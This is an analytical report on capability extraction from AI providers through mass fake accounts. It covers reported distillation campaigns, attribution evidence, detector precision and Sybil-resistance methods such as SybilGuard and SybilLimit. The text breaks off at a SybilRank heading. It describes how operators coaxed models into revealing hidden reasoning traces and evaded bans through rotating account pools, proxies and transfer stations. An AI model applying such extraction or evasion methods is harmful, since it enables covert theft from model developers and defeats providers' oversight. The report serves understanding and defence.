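# Can AI providers stop capability extraction through mass fake accounts?

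## Fake accounts and distillation: what the terms mean

In capability extraction through mass fake accounts, a rival copies an AI model by opening thousands of accounts under false names, collecting the model's answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

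A frontier model is one close to the best in existence, and a closed one stays on its developer's machines. Customers never receive a copy and instead use it through a chat window or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The provider logs and bills each exchange, which is one request to the model and its answer. A closed frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to query. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) starts from that gap because it makes copying through the API attractive.

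### Accounts, operators and Sybil attacks

An account is a login or API key through which a provider serves and bills a user. An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts. The provider can see accounts but has to infer who operates them. In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many accounts to pose as many independent users. Together, these accounts form a Sybil pool. The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, which separates entities (the actual participants) from identities (the names others know them by) and defines the attack as forging multiple identities.

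Providers limit how fast one account may send requests, look for accounts that behave oddly, and ban the ones they catch. With a pool of accounts, a distiller can send more requests in total and spread them out so that each account looks less unusual. Each ban also matters less to the distiller, because banned accounts can be replaced. Anthropic found that a new account took the place of each one it banned.

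Several other arrangements look much the same to the provider. A botnet of stolen accounts also has one operator, but each account belongs to a real customer with a genuine payment card and a history. Sign-up checks don't catch these accounts because the customers signed up honestly, and closing an account hurts the victim. Real pools contain both fake and stolen accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the proxy services that supply distillers create accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies.

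Those proxy services, or transfer stations, resell access to AI models through pools of accounts they control. Running one fits the definition of a Sybil attack, since one operator poses as many users. But much of the traffic can come from real people with ordinary questions who live where the provider does not sell access, so a provider that finds a Sybil pool has not necessarily found a distiller. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 simultaneous accounts that mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer traffic.

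A company with many legitimate keys also has one operator and many credentials, but it doesn't pretend to be many unrelated customers. Its keys normally sit under one billing organisation, so the provider already knows that they belong together. Its behaviour can still be identical to that of a fake-account campaign. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated a company that spread one queue of work over ten of its own keys, and the timing detector flagged it just as it flagged a campaign. The hard cases are honest groups whose accounts share a job queue but not a bill, such as a team whose members each signed up separately.

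According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies it names buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers. A real person may use each of these accounts, but it is still a Sybil attack if one organisation controls them while they pass for unconnected customers.

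### Douceur's impossibility result

Peer-to-peer systems often protect themselves through redundancy, for example by storing a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. This protection fails if the several machines are really one. Douceur asked whether a participant can tell that two strangers on the network are distinct when no trusted agency vouches for them, and proved four lemmas about this question.

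The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are different people is to do something that one person could not do alone, such as solve two hard computational puzzles at once. The test's reliability depends on how equal the participants' resources are. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities, so one with a thousand times the computing power can pass as a thousand participants.

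The tests must also be simultaneous. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same resources to pass one test after another, without limit.

The scheme still fails if accepted participants can vouch for newcomers. Suppose a newcomer is admitted once q participants vouch for it. Then q colluding attackers can admit as many invented identities as they like. If the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even a single attacker with minimal resources can obtain |C|/q identities (rounded down), where |C| is the number of honest participants. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of q honest participants in turn, and each group vouches for the identity it tested. With 10,000 honest participants and ten required to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can obtain 1,000 identities.

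Without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and a new identity needs more others to vouch for it than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur judged that, in a large system, these conditions are unjustified as assumptions and unachievable in practice.

Douceur's theorem does not apply to an AI provider, because the provider is a central authority that issues every account. Unlike the strangers in Douceur's model, the provider can also keep one permanent record and refuse a card or passport it has seen before.

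Escaping the theorem does not solve the problem, however. *The Sybil Attack* assumes an authority that knows which identity belongs to whom. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says trusted certification is the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack completely, but notes that the authority must give each entity exactly one identity and that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. A provider that issues 24,000 accounts to one operator has certified the accounts without establishing anything about the operator.

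In practice, the provider relies on card issuers, telephone companies, e-mail services and the bodies that allocate network addresses for what it knows about operators. Douceur called such arrangements implicit authorities and warned that a change in the mechanism a system relies on can remove the protection without anyone noticing. His example was a storage system that identified machines partly by their IP addresses, and so depended on how those addresses were centrally allocated. The warning also applies to AI providers. Anthropic describes a pool of accounts built with residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards, each of which defeats one of the checks that depend on outside institutions.

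The measure of success also differs. In a peer-to-peer system, a modest share of false identities can corrupt the result. A provider loses something only when an account collects useful answers, so a few hundred surviving fake accounts may matter little if they collect little. For a provider, success therefore depends on how many answers attackers collect, how much they pay for them, and how useful those answers are for training.

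### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Over an API it goes roughly as follows. The distiller assembles prompts that cover the skill it wants, for instance programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, usually discarding the bad ones. It then fine-tunes the student, that is, continues the training of an existing model on the stored pairs. Text reaches the student as tokens (words or pieces of words), and fine-tuning adjusts its internal parameters to reduce the quantity

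loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt, answer so far),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over every token of every stored answer. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, and with enough varied examples this carries over to prompts outside the collection.

A small experiment by Khilar shows how much training on question-and-answer pairs can improve a student model. A student with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, began at 3.5% on a test of school mathematics problems. Training on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 pairs raised its score by 7.5, 10.4 and 15.9 percentage points. Another small student gained 9.8 points from the first 100 prompts and nothing more from 900, because it already had the skill and only needed to learn the expected format. The answers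 came from published datasets, not from a live frontier model, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the gain in a real campaign. They do suggest that an exchange helps a distiller most when the student lacks the skill.

The teacher can supply grades as well as answers. In one campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude graded responses against a rubric, which made it a source of reward for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and is scored on the results). This still counts as distillation because grades are also outputs.

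Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation legitimate and useful. Illicit distillation is covert, large-scale distillation of a model without its developer's permission. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines a distillation attack in much the same way. Illicit distillation uses the same training procedure as legitimate distillation but differs in consent, concealment and scale, none of which is visible in a single exchange with the model.

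Distillers especially want reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes while working out an answer. The final answer to a programming problem may be a few corrected lines, but the trace records which explanations the model considered, which it dropped and how it checked the result, so the student has many more steps to imitate. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, that in Anthropic's own tests, students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while students trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. These figures don't compare full traces with bare answers, where the gap could be larger.

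Providers now usually hide the trace, but this does not necessarily remove its value. *TraceForge* (2026) discusses an earlier method, Trace Inversion, that generates a plausible trace from the question, the answer and, where available, a summary. Training on these synthetic traces worked better than training on answers alone, and in some settings better than training on the original traces, though the results in coding were weaker.

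Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained network. Stealing the weights takes a break-in or an insider, and it gives the thief an exact copy that works without further contact with the developer. A distiller buys access to the model and uses its answers to train a different network, which approximates the original and captures only what those answers reveal. Secure servers protect the weights but don't prevent distillation, because the provider sends out the answers as part of its normal service. However, a distiller who queries the model has to send thousands or millions of requests, and the provider can look for signs of distillation in its logs.

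### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Three numbers describe a detector. Recall is the share of guilty cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The last two are easy to confuse, but when guilty cases are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision.

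For example, if a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fake, a detector with a recall of 90% flags 22,500 of the fakes. The number of honest accounts it wrongly flags depends on its error rate among the other 9,975,000.

| False-positive rate (per account) | Fake accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,500 | 99,750 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 22,500 | 9,975 | 69% |
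| 0.01% | 22,500 | about 1,000 | 96% |

If a provider banned every account its detector flagged, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts, the provider would ban more than four honest customers for every fake account. Catching every fake account at the same 1% error rate would raise precision only from 18% to 20%. Honest accounts so outnumber fake ones that precision depends mainly on how often the detector wrongly flags them.

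The unit in which false positives are counted matters just as much. 许 reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, apparently per request, for the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract reasoning. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster on customers whose work resembles extraction, so fewer customers would be flagged, but those customers would be flagged more often. Either way, a per-request rate cannot go into the table above.

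High precision can also come with low recall. When Khilar planted 50 colluding accounts in real chat logs, one detector flagged groups in which 94 to 100% of the accounts were colluders, but those groups contained only 12 to 31% of all the colluders. Banning the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running, though they would be good starting points for an investigator looking for the rest.

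### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can first try to stop extraction at sign-up, before the account has received any answers. It can ask for proof of identity or make accounts more expensive to obtain, though either measure places some burden on honest new users.

Once accounts are active, the provider can compare them to look for linkage, meaning evidence that two accounts share an operator. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing revealed one of the campaigns that Anthropic described.

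A provider can also examine the questions, regardless of who asks them. This is difficult because of benign coordination, the tendency of honest users to resemble one another. Khilar notes, for example, that a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller.

Finally, the provider can change its answers so that they are less useful for training another model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Changing the answers for every customer has a wider effect, because laboratories also buy transcripts of ordinary users' exchanges that resellers have saved, as Anthropic found. A laboratory that buys these transcripts needs no account that the provider could refuse, and the questions in them come from the ordinary users.

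## The extraction campaigns reported so far

A campaign is a sustained effort by one organisation to collect the outputs of another company's model for training. It counts as one campaign however many accounts, resellers and routes the organisation uses. Accounts would be a poor unit to count by because several laboratories may share the same pool of accounts, and a laboratory may switch between pools.

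The laboratories accused by name are all Chinese. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, which is one reason they go through intermediaries.

The reported campaigns collect answers in four ways. A laboratory can send its own questions in bulk, usually built on a shared template. It can relay its customers' requests to the rival model and keep the answers. It can buy transcripts that somebody else has logged. Or it can secretly own a transfer station, whose paying customers write the questions. Some laboratories have used more than one method. DeepSeek and Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models) sent questions in bulk and relayed customers' requests, and MiniMax sent questions in bulk and owned a transfer station.

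### Bulk querying with a shared template

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gives an example of the prompts it saw. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The accounts in an extraction campaign are interchangeable. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hundreds of unrelated customers would not switch together so quickly, so the shift is good evidence that a single operator controlled the accounts.

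Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured. It added the same prompt to every request and collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of Anthropic's large publicly available models. The requests focused on software engineering, long tasks and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

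Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude largely as a processing tool. It ran previously captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them up for its own GLM models. It also had Claude grade model outputs, filter training data and write new tasks with solutions. Many exchanges in such a campaign therefore improve existing training text without adding any, so a count of exchanges overstates how many separate examples the lab gained.

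Several campaigns tried to get the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning traces in its visible answers. One laboratory first sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. The share of attempts blocked is a poor measure of a defence against this kind of search, because a distiller who finds one working technique can repeat it until the provider notices.

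### Relays of customers' requests

In a relay, an intermediary forwards real users' requests to another company's model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training.

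DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Those customers bring long, realistic programming problems that a laboratory would otherwise have to invent or pay for.

A relay gives the laboratory's customer a better answer, and the same exchange can become a training example for a later model. Only saved exchanges can be used for training, so the 300,000 relayed requests are an upper limit on the training examples from those ten days. Relays are also hard to recognise from their content, because the questions come from ordinary users.

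Xiaomi's campaign differed in that its customers received answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models. Xiaomi saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude to generate training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered, and then extended, a free trial of one model to gather sessions to replay. Its evidence is that most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. But a company might also run a free trial to attract customers and only afterwards see a use for the logs.

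Kimi and DeepSeek customers did not know where their data went. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed another user's requests, which contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

### Purchased transcripts

SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training data. Anthropic traces the transcripts to applications and routing services that connected users to Claude, logged their conversations and sold the logs.

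Here the laboratory runs no fake accounts, so account detection alone cannot stop it from getting transcripts. If the seller is a transfer station, the provider can ban the station's accounts and cut off future transcripts, but it cannot recall those already sold. If the seller is an ordinary application with a valid contract and its own billing account, there may be no fake accounts to find. The provider would then have to detect the sale or make the transcripts less useful before anyone sells them.

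The buyer is safer this way, but it cannot choose the questions or follow up on an interesting answer, and it gets whatever mix of tasks the users bring. This matters less when many of the users are programmers, since coding is one of the skills distillers most want.

SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. That may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases, which would not otherwise appear in its account records.

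### Transfer stations and their owners

A transfer station forwards every request through its own pool of accounts, so the provider sees only the pool account and not the customer behind it. Large stations also split their traffic among the provider's own API, cloud platforms that offer the same models, and aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through one interface. As a result, no single company sees the whole campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that some aggregators automatically obscure information about the user, and that distillers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

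Alibaba's campaign used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the same accounts. So even if two accounts belong to one station, different laboratories may have used them.

Heavy traffic from a station can also come from uses other than distillation. A China-based studio used Claude to play most of the supposed singles on its network of dating apps, and it reached Claude through the same kind of Chinese reseller. Its fake profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day, which is not far below the 200,000 a day that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu.

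MiniMax went further and built its own station through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The station sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges for training. The product list supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because reselling American models in a country where they are unavailable could be profitable in itself, and listing MiniMax's models might have revealed the owner. If Anthropic is right, the station gives MiniMax realistic questions from customers whose fees help pay for the answers.

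### How large the campaigns were

The table gives the figures from Anthropic's February report and Anthropic's September report. The February figures come without dates.

| Report | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | hundreds, part of the same 24,000 |
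| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | part of the same 24,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in a ten-day relay |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in a ten-day operation |
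| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The September rows add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The increase probably reflects both real growth and better detection, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. They also cover only traffic that Anthropic noticed and could attribute. SenseTime's purchases and MiniMax's station have no totals.

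For four operations, the exchanges, accounts and days match well enough to work out how hard each account worked.

| Operation | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu's cleaning of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi's replays | over 400,000 | 20 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
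| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | about 6 |

At Alibaba's rate, an account sends a request every 100 seconds, day and night. Nobody types that much, but a programmer's coding agent can make hundreds of requests in a day, so the rate alone would not prove abuse. Six requests a day is light use even for a person, so a per-account limit strict enough to catch Moonshot's relay would also catch a large share of honest customers.

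These averages are rough. Accounts banned partway through a period push the average down, and a station's accounts may have carried other customers' requests. Zhipu's figure is the least certain. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days, a total that probably includes the 770,609. If all of these exchanges went through the 273 accounts, the rate was about 1,100 a day per account, higher than Alibaba's.

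Alibaba's total in the figures that became public in June 2026 was 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. By September the number of exchanges was five times as high, but the largest pool that Anthropic described had a fifth as many accounts as the June total.

The later count runs to the end of July, so later traffic explains part of the gap. But even at the peak rate of 3 million exchanges a day, the extra 122 million would have taken about 41 days. Later traffic could explain the whole gap only if the June count stopped by about 20 June and Alibaba then ran at its peak rate until the end of July. It is more likely that, after June, investigators also traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

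The account figures probably measure different things. The 3,500 accounts were active on a single day, while the 25,000 figure looks like a running total that includes banned accounts and their replacements. On the June figures, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, which would take less than a day and a half at the peak rate. If the accounts were used at anywhere near that rate, most did not last long.

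### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its most detailed case, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September 2026. It describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a form that the requester could read, without breaking into any database or defeating the encryption.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the extraction pattern. By 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

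That is two matching prompts per user per day, even fewer than in Moonshot's relay of Claude. The users may have sent other prompts too, but OpenAI could hardly have found this operation by looking for heavy users. The 15,000 users may not all have been fake accounts. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so unrelated people may have found the same trick or passed it on. OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot.

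OpenAI had already told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods and third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI was closing whole networks of accounts, thousands and sometimes tens of thousands a week.

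Google's published case is much smaller. TechInformed describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to force reasoning traces out of Gemini, Google's family of models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the same number. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent Claude that many requests in about 50 minutes. A small campaign can still do damage if it targets something specific, but the campaigns differ so much in scale that it is hard to treat the American companies' reports as measurements of one phenomenon.

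### The joint advisory and its dates

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, starting by late 2024. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction. Anthropic's two reports cover all of these companies except StepFun, and add Xiaomi and SenseTime.

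The agencies also make the stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show how much the collected data improved the companies' models. DeepSeek trained V3, its main general-purpose model, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text before any fine-tuning, so a few billion tokens from American models would be a tiny part of the total. They could still matter a great deal, because a model learns its reasoning style and its habits as an assistant largely in the later stages of training, from far less text. The agencies don't compare models trained with and without the extracted data, which would be needed to settle the question.

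The advisory's dates are a more basic problem. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1.

| Model | First public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | **December 2024** |
| **DeepSeek R1** | **January 2025** |
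| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the twelve models came out after R1. Two more, which the advisory calls "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. The closest names are GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time for R1.

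DeepSeek's reuse of names for updated models is a partial explanation. It released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and the final V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole series, most of the list becomes possible, although only the last of these versions came late enough to have been trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs. Even then, the stated period is wrong, because three of the models appeared after mid-2025.

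The error affects one of the advisory's arguments. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek finished in December 2024, before most of the listed models existed. V3 could have been trained on data from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but not from Claude Sonnet 4.

MiniMax's entry has a similar flaw. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for the M2 model, which MiniMax had released in October. Again, the agencies may have meant a later version of M2. Moonshot's entry includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and run, so distilling it requires no account. StepFun's dates, by contrast, are consistent. These flaws do not show that the distillation did not happen, but they make the lists unreliable evidence about which American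 model helped to train which Chinese one.

### The evidence for attribution

A provider that accuses a laboratory of illicit distillation has to show that a set of accounts acted together, that the laboratory was behind them, and that it used the answers for training. The published evidence is strongest on whether the accounts acted together and weaker on the other two points.

For the February cases, Anthropic cites matching network addresses, request metadata (information attached to a request, other than its text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Payment methods, addresses and timing can link accounts to one another, but if the accounts run through a transfer station, they may identify only the station.

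Anthropic writes that the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic also matched the company's public product plans. If these matches are as described, they are strong evidence, since a reseller has no obvious reason to imitate a particular laboratory's staff.

But outsiders cannot check these claims. Anthropic has not published the metadata, account lists or logs. In its September report, it listed domain names and a network address for the dating-app network so other companies can look for it, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, because a distiller that knew which trace had given it away would remove that trace.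 But withholding the evidence also leaves the public relying on the word of companies that compete with the accused and want the US government to restrict them. Anthropic presents the campaigns as an argument for export controls on advanced chips.

The accusers support one another to some extent, since Anthropic and OpenAI hold separate logs and both point to Moonshot. But the companies exchange information about these campaigns, and the government, the third accuser, may have relied on what they told it. The three accusations therefore can't be treated as the results of three independent investigations.

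The dispute over Kimi K3 shows that even a very specific accusation may come with little public evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Fable is the most capable model that Anthropic sells to the public. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The joint advisory repeated the charge in September. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, names Opus as the main target and does not mention Fable. This does not contradict the government's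 claim about K3, but the public case for that claim still consists of official statements.

The named laboratories probably obtained large numbers of answers through fake accounts. The descriptions are detailed, inventing them would hurt the companies, and the methods match what transfer stations openly sell. The claim that the laboratories' progress depends on those answers has much less support.

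### How China and the accused companies replied

The main public replies have come from the Chinese government. In July it rejected the accusation against Moonshot and insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). After the joint advisory, the foreign ministry dismissed the charges as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

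The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

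Much of the spokesperson's reported response defends distillation in general, which the American agencies also call legitimate. It does not address the fake accounts, the stolen payment cards or the relayed customers. The comparison with American companies distilling Chinese models is incomplete, because many Chinese models are free to download and their developers often permit distillation.

The charge of double standards still has some force, and not only in China. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to the February report. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been sued over its training data, and had settled one suit for $1.5 billion with authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The lawsuits affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves but have no bearing on whether the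 campaigns took place.

The companies themselves have been quieter. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, and the article carries no answer.

China's internet regulator appears to take the relay allegations seriously. It is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation doesn't prove the allegations, but the regulator may be able to examine the companies' own records, which would show whether they forwarded their customers' requests.

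## Detecting fake accounts from social graphs

On a social network, users link their accounts to those of people they know, and researchers have used these links to find fake accounts. One person can open thousands of accounts but can't easily persuade thousands of strangers to vouch for them. If that is right, the links can limit how many fakes get through no matter how many the attacker creates, which no check on individual accounts can do.

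### Trust graphs and attack edges

In a trust graph, each point, or node, is an account, and each link, or edge, joins two accounts whose owners trust each other. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) assumes this trust is strong, like that between colleagues or relatives.

The graph has an honest region and a Sybil region, which contains the attacker's accounts. An attack edge is a link between an honest account and a fake one, which the attacker creates by fooling an honest person into trusting the fake. Stolen accounts count as fake here because the attacker controls them, so their links to honest accounts become attack edges.

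Graph-based detection assumes that an attacker can easily create fake accounts and link them to one another, but can get few links to honest people because each one requires somebody's trust. The number of these links, called attack edges, would therefore not grow with the number of fakes. The method also assumes that honest people are well connected to one another. If these assumptions hold, an attacker with many fakes creates a small cut in the graph, meaning a small set of links whose removal would separate a large number of accounts from the rest. Honest friendships alone would not produce such a cut. An observer who starts from an account known to be honest can then tell which side of the cut is honest.

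Finding the smallest cut directly is intractable in a large graph, so the methods rely on random walks. A random walk moves from account to account by following a randomly chosen link at each step. After enough steps, its position no longer depends on where it began, and every link is equally likely to be the last one it crossed. The number of steps this takes is the graph's mixing time. A graph with n accounts is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to log n. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) tested three real networks of up to nearly a million accounts and concluded that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

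Short walks matter because they rarely leave the honest region. If a graph has n accounts and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. With a million accounts and 100 attack edges, a ten-step walk has at most a 0.1% chance of crossing one. In a fast-mixing graph, such a walk can still end almost anywhere in the honest region.

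### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard lets one account, the verifier, decide whether to accept another, the suspect, without a central authority.

1. Each account fixes a random pairing of its incoming and outgoing links. From then on, any walk that arrives by a given link leaves by the link paired with it. Yu and colleagues call such a walk a random route.
2. The verifier and the suspect each send out routes of a set length, about 2,000 steps in a network of a million accounts.
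3. The verifier accepts the suspect if enough of the verifier's routes cross the suspect's routes.

Two honest routes of this length very probably meet, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. A fake's route has to cross an attack edge to meet a verifier's route that stays in the honest region. Because of the fixed pairings, all routes that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. The protocol accepts one identity for each number of remaining steps, so with routes of 2,000 steps, each attack edge lets in at most about 2,000 fakes, no matter how many the attacker creates.

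SybilLimit reduces this number to about ten. Each account sends out many short routes, and the verifier considers a suspect only if a route from each ends on the same link, called the tail. Suppose the honest region has m links and each account sends r routes of w steps. One attack edge then gives the attacker about r × w tails at which to register fakes. Each tail has a chance of roughly r/m of matching one of the verifier's, so the expected number of matches is r²w/m. Two honest accounts need r to be around √m to share a tail reliably. The expected number of matches is then about w, which is around ten in a fast-mixing graph.

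Some of the verifier's routes will still cross attack edges, and the attacker can then choose where those routes end. SybilLimit therefore caps how many suspects each tail can admit.

The published figures for a simulated network of a million honest accounts show how much the change matters.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Fakes accepted with 100 attack edges | about 200,000 | about 1,000 |
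| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest accounts | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges beyond which the bound fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on mixing time can reduce the number of accepted fakes per attack edge below some constant. SybilLimit is within a factor of log n of that bound, so better algorithms of this kind could improve on it only modestly. The total number of accepted fakes still depends on the number of attack edges.

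### SybilRank at Tuenti

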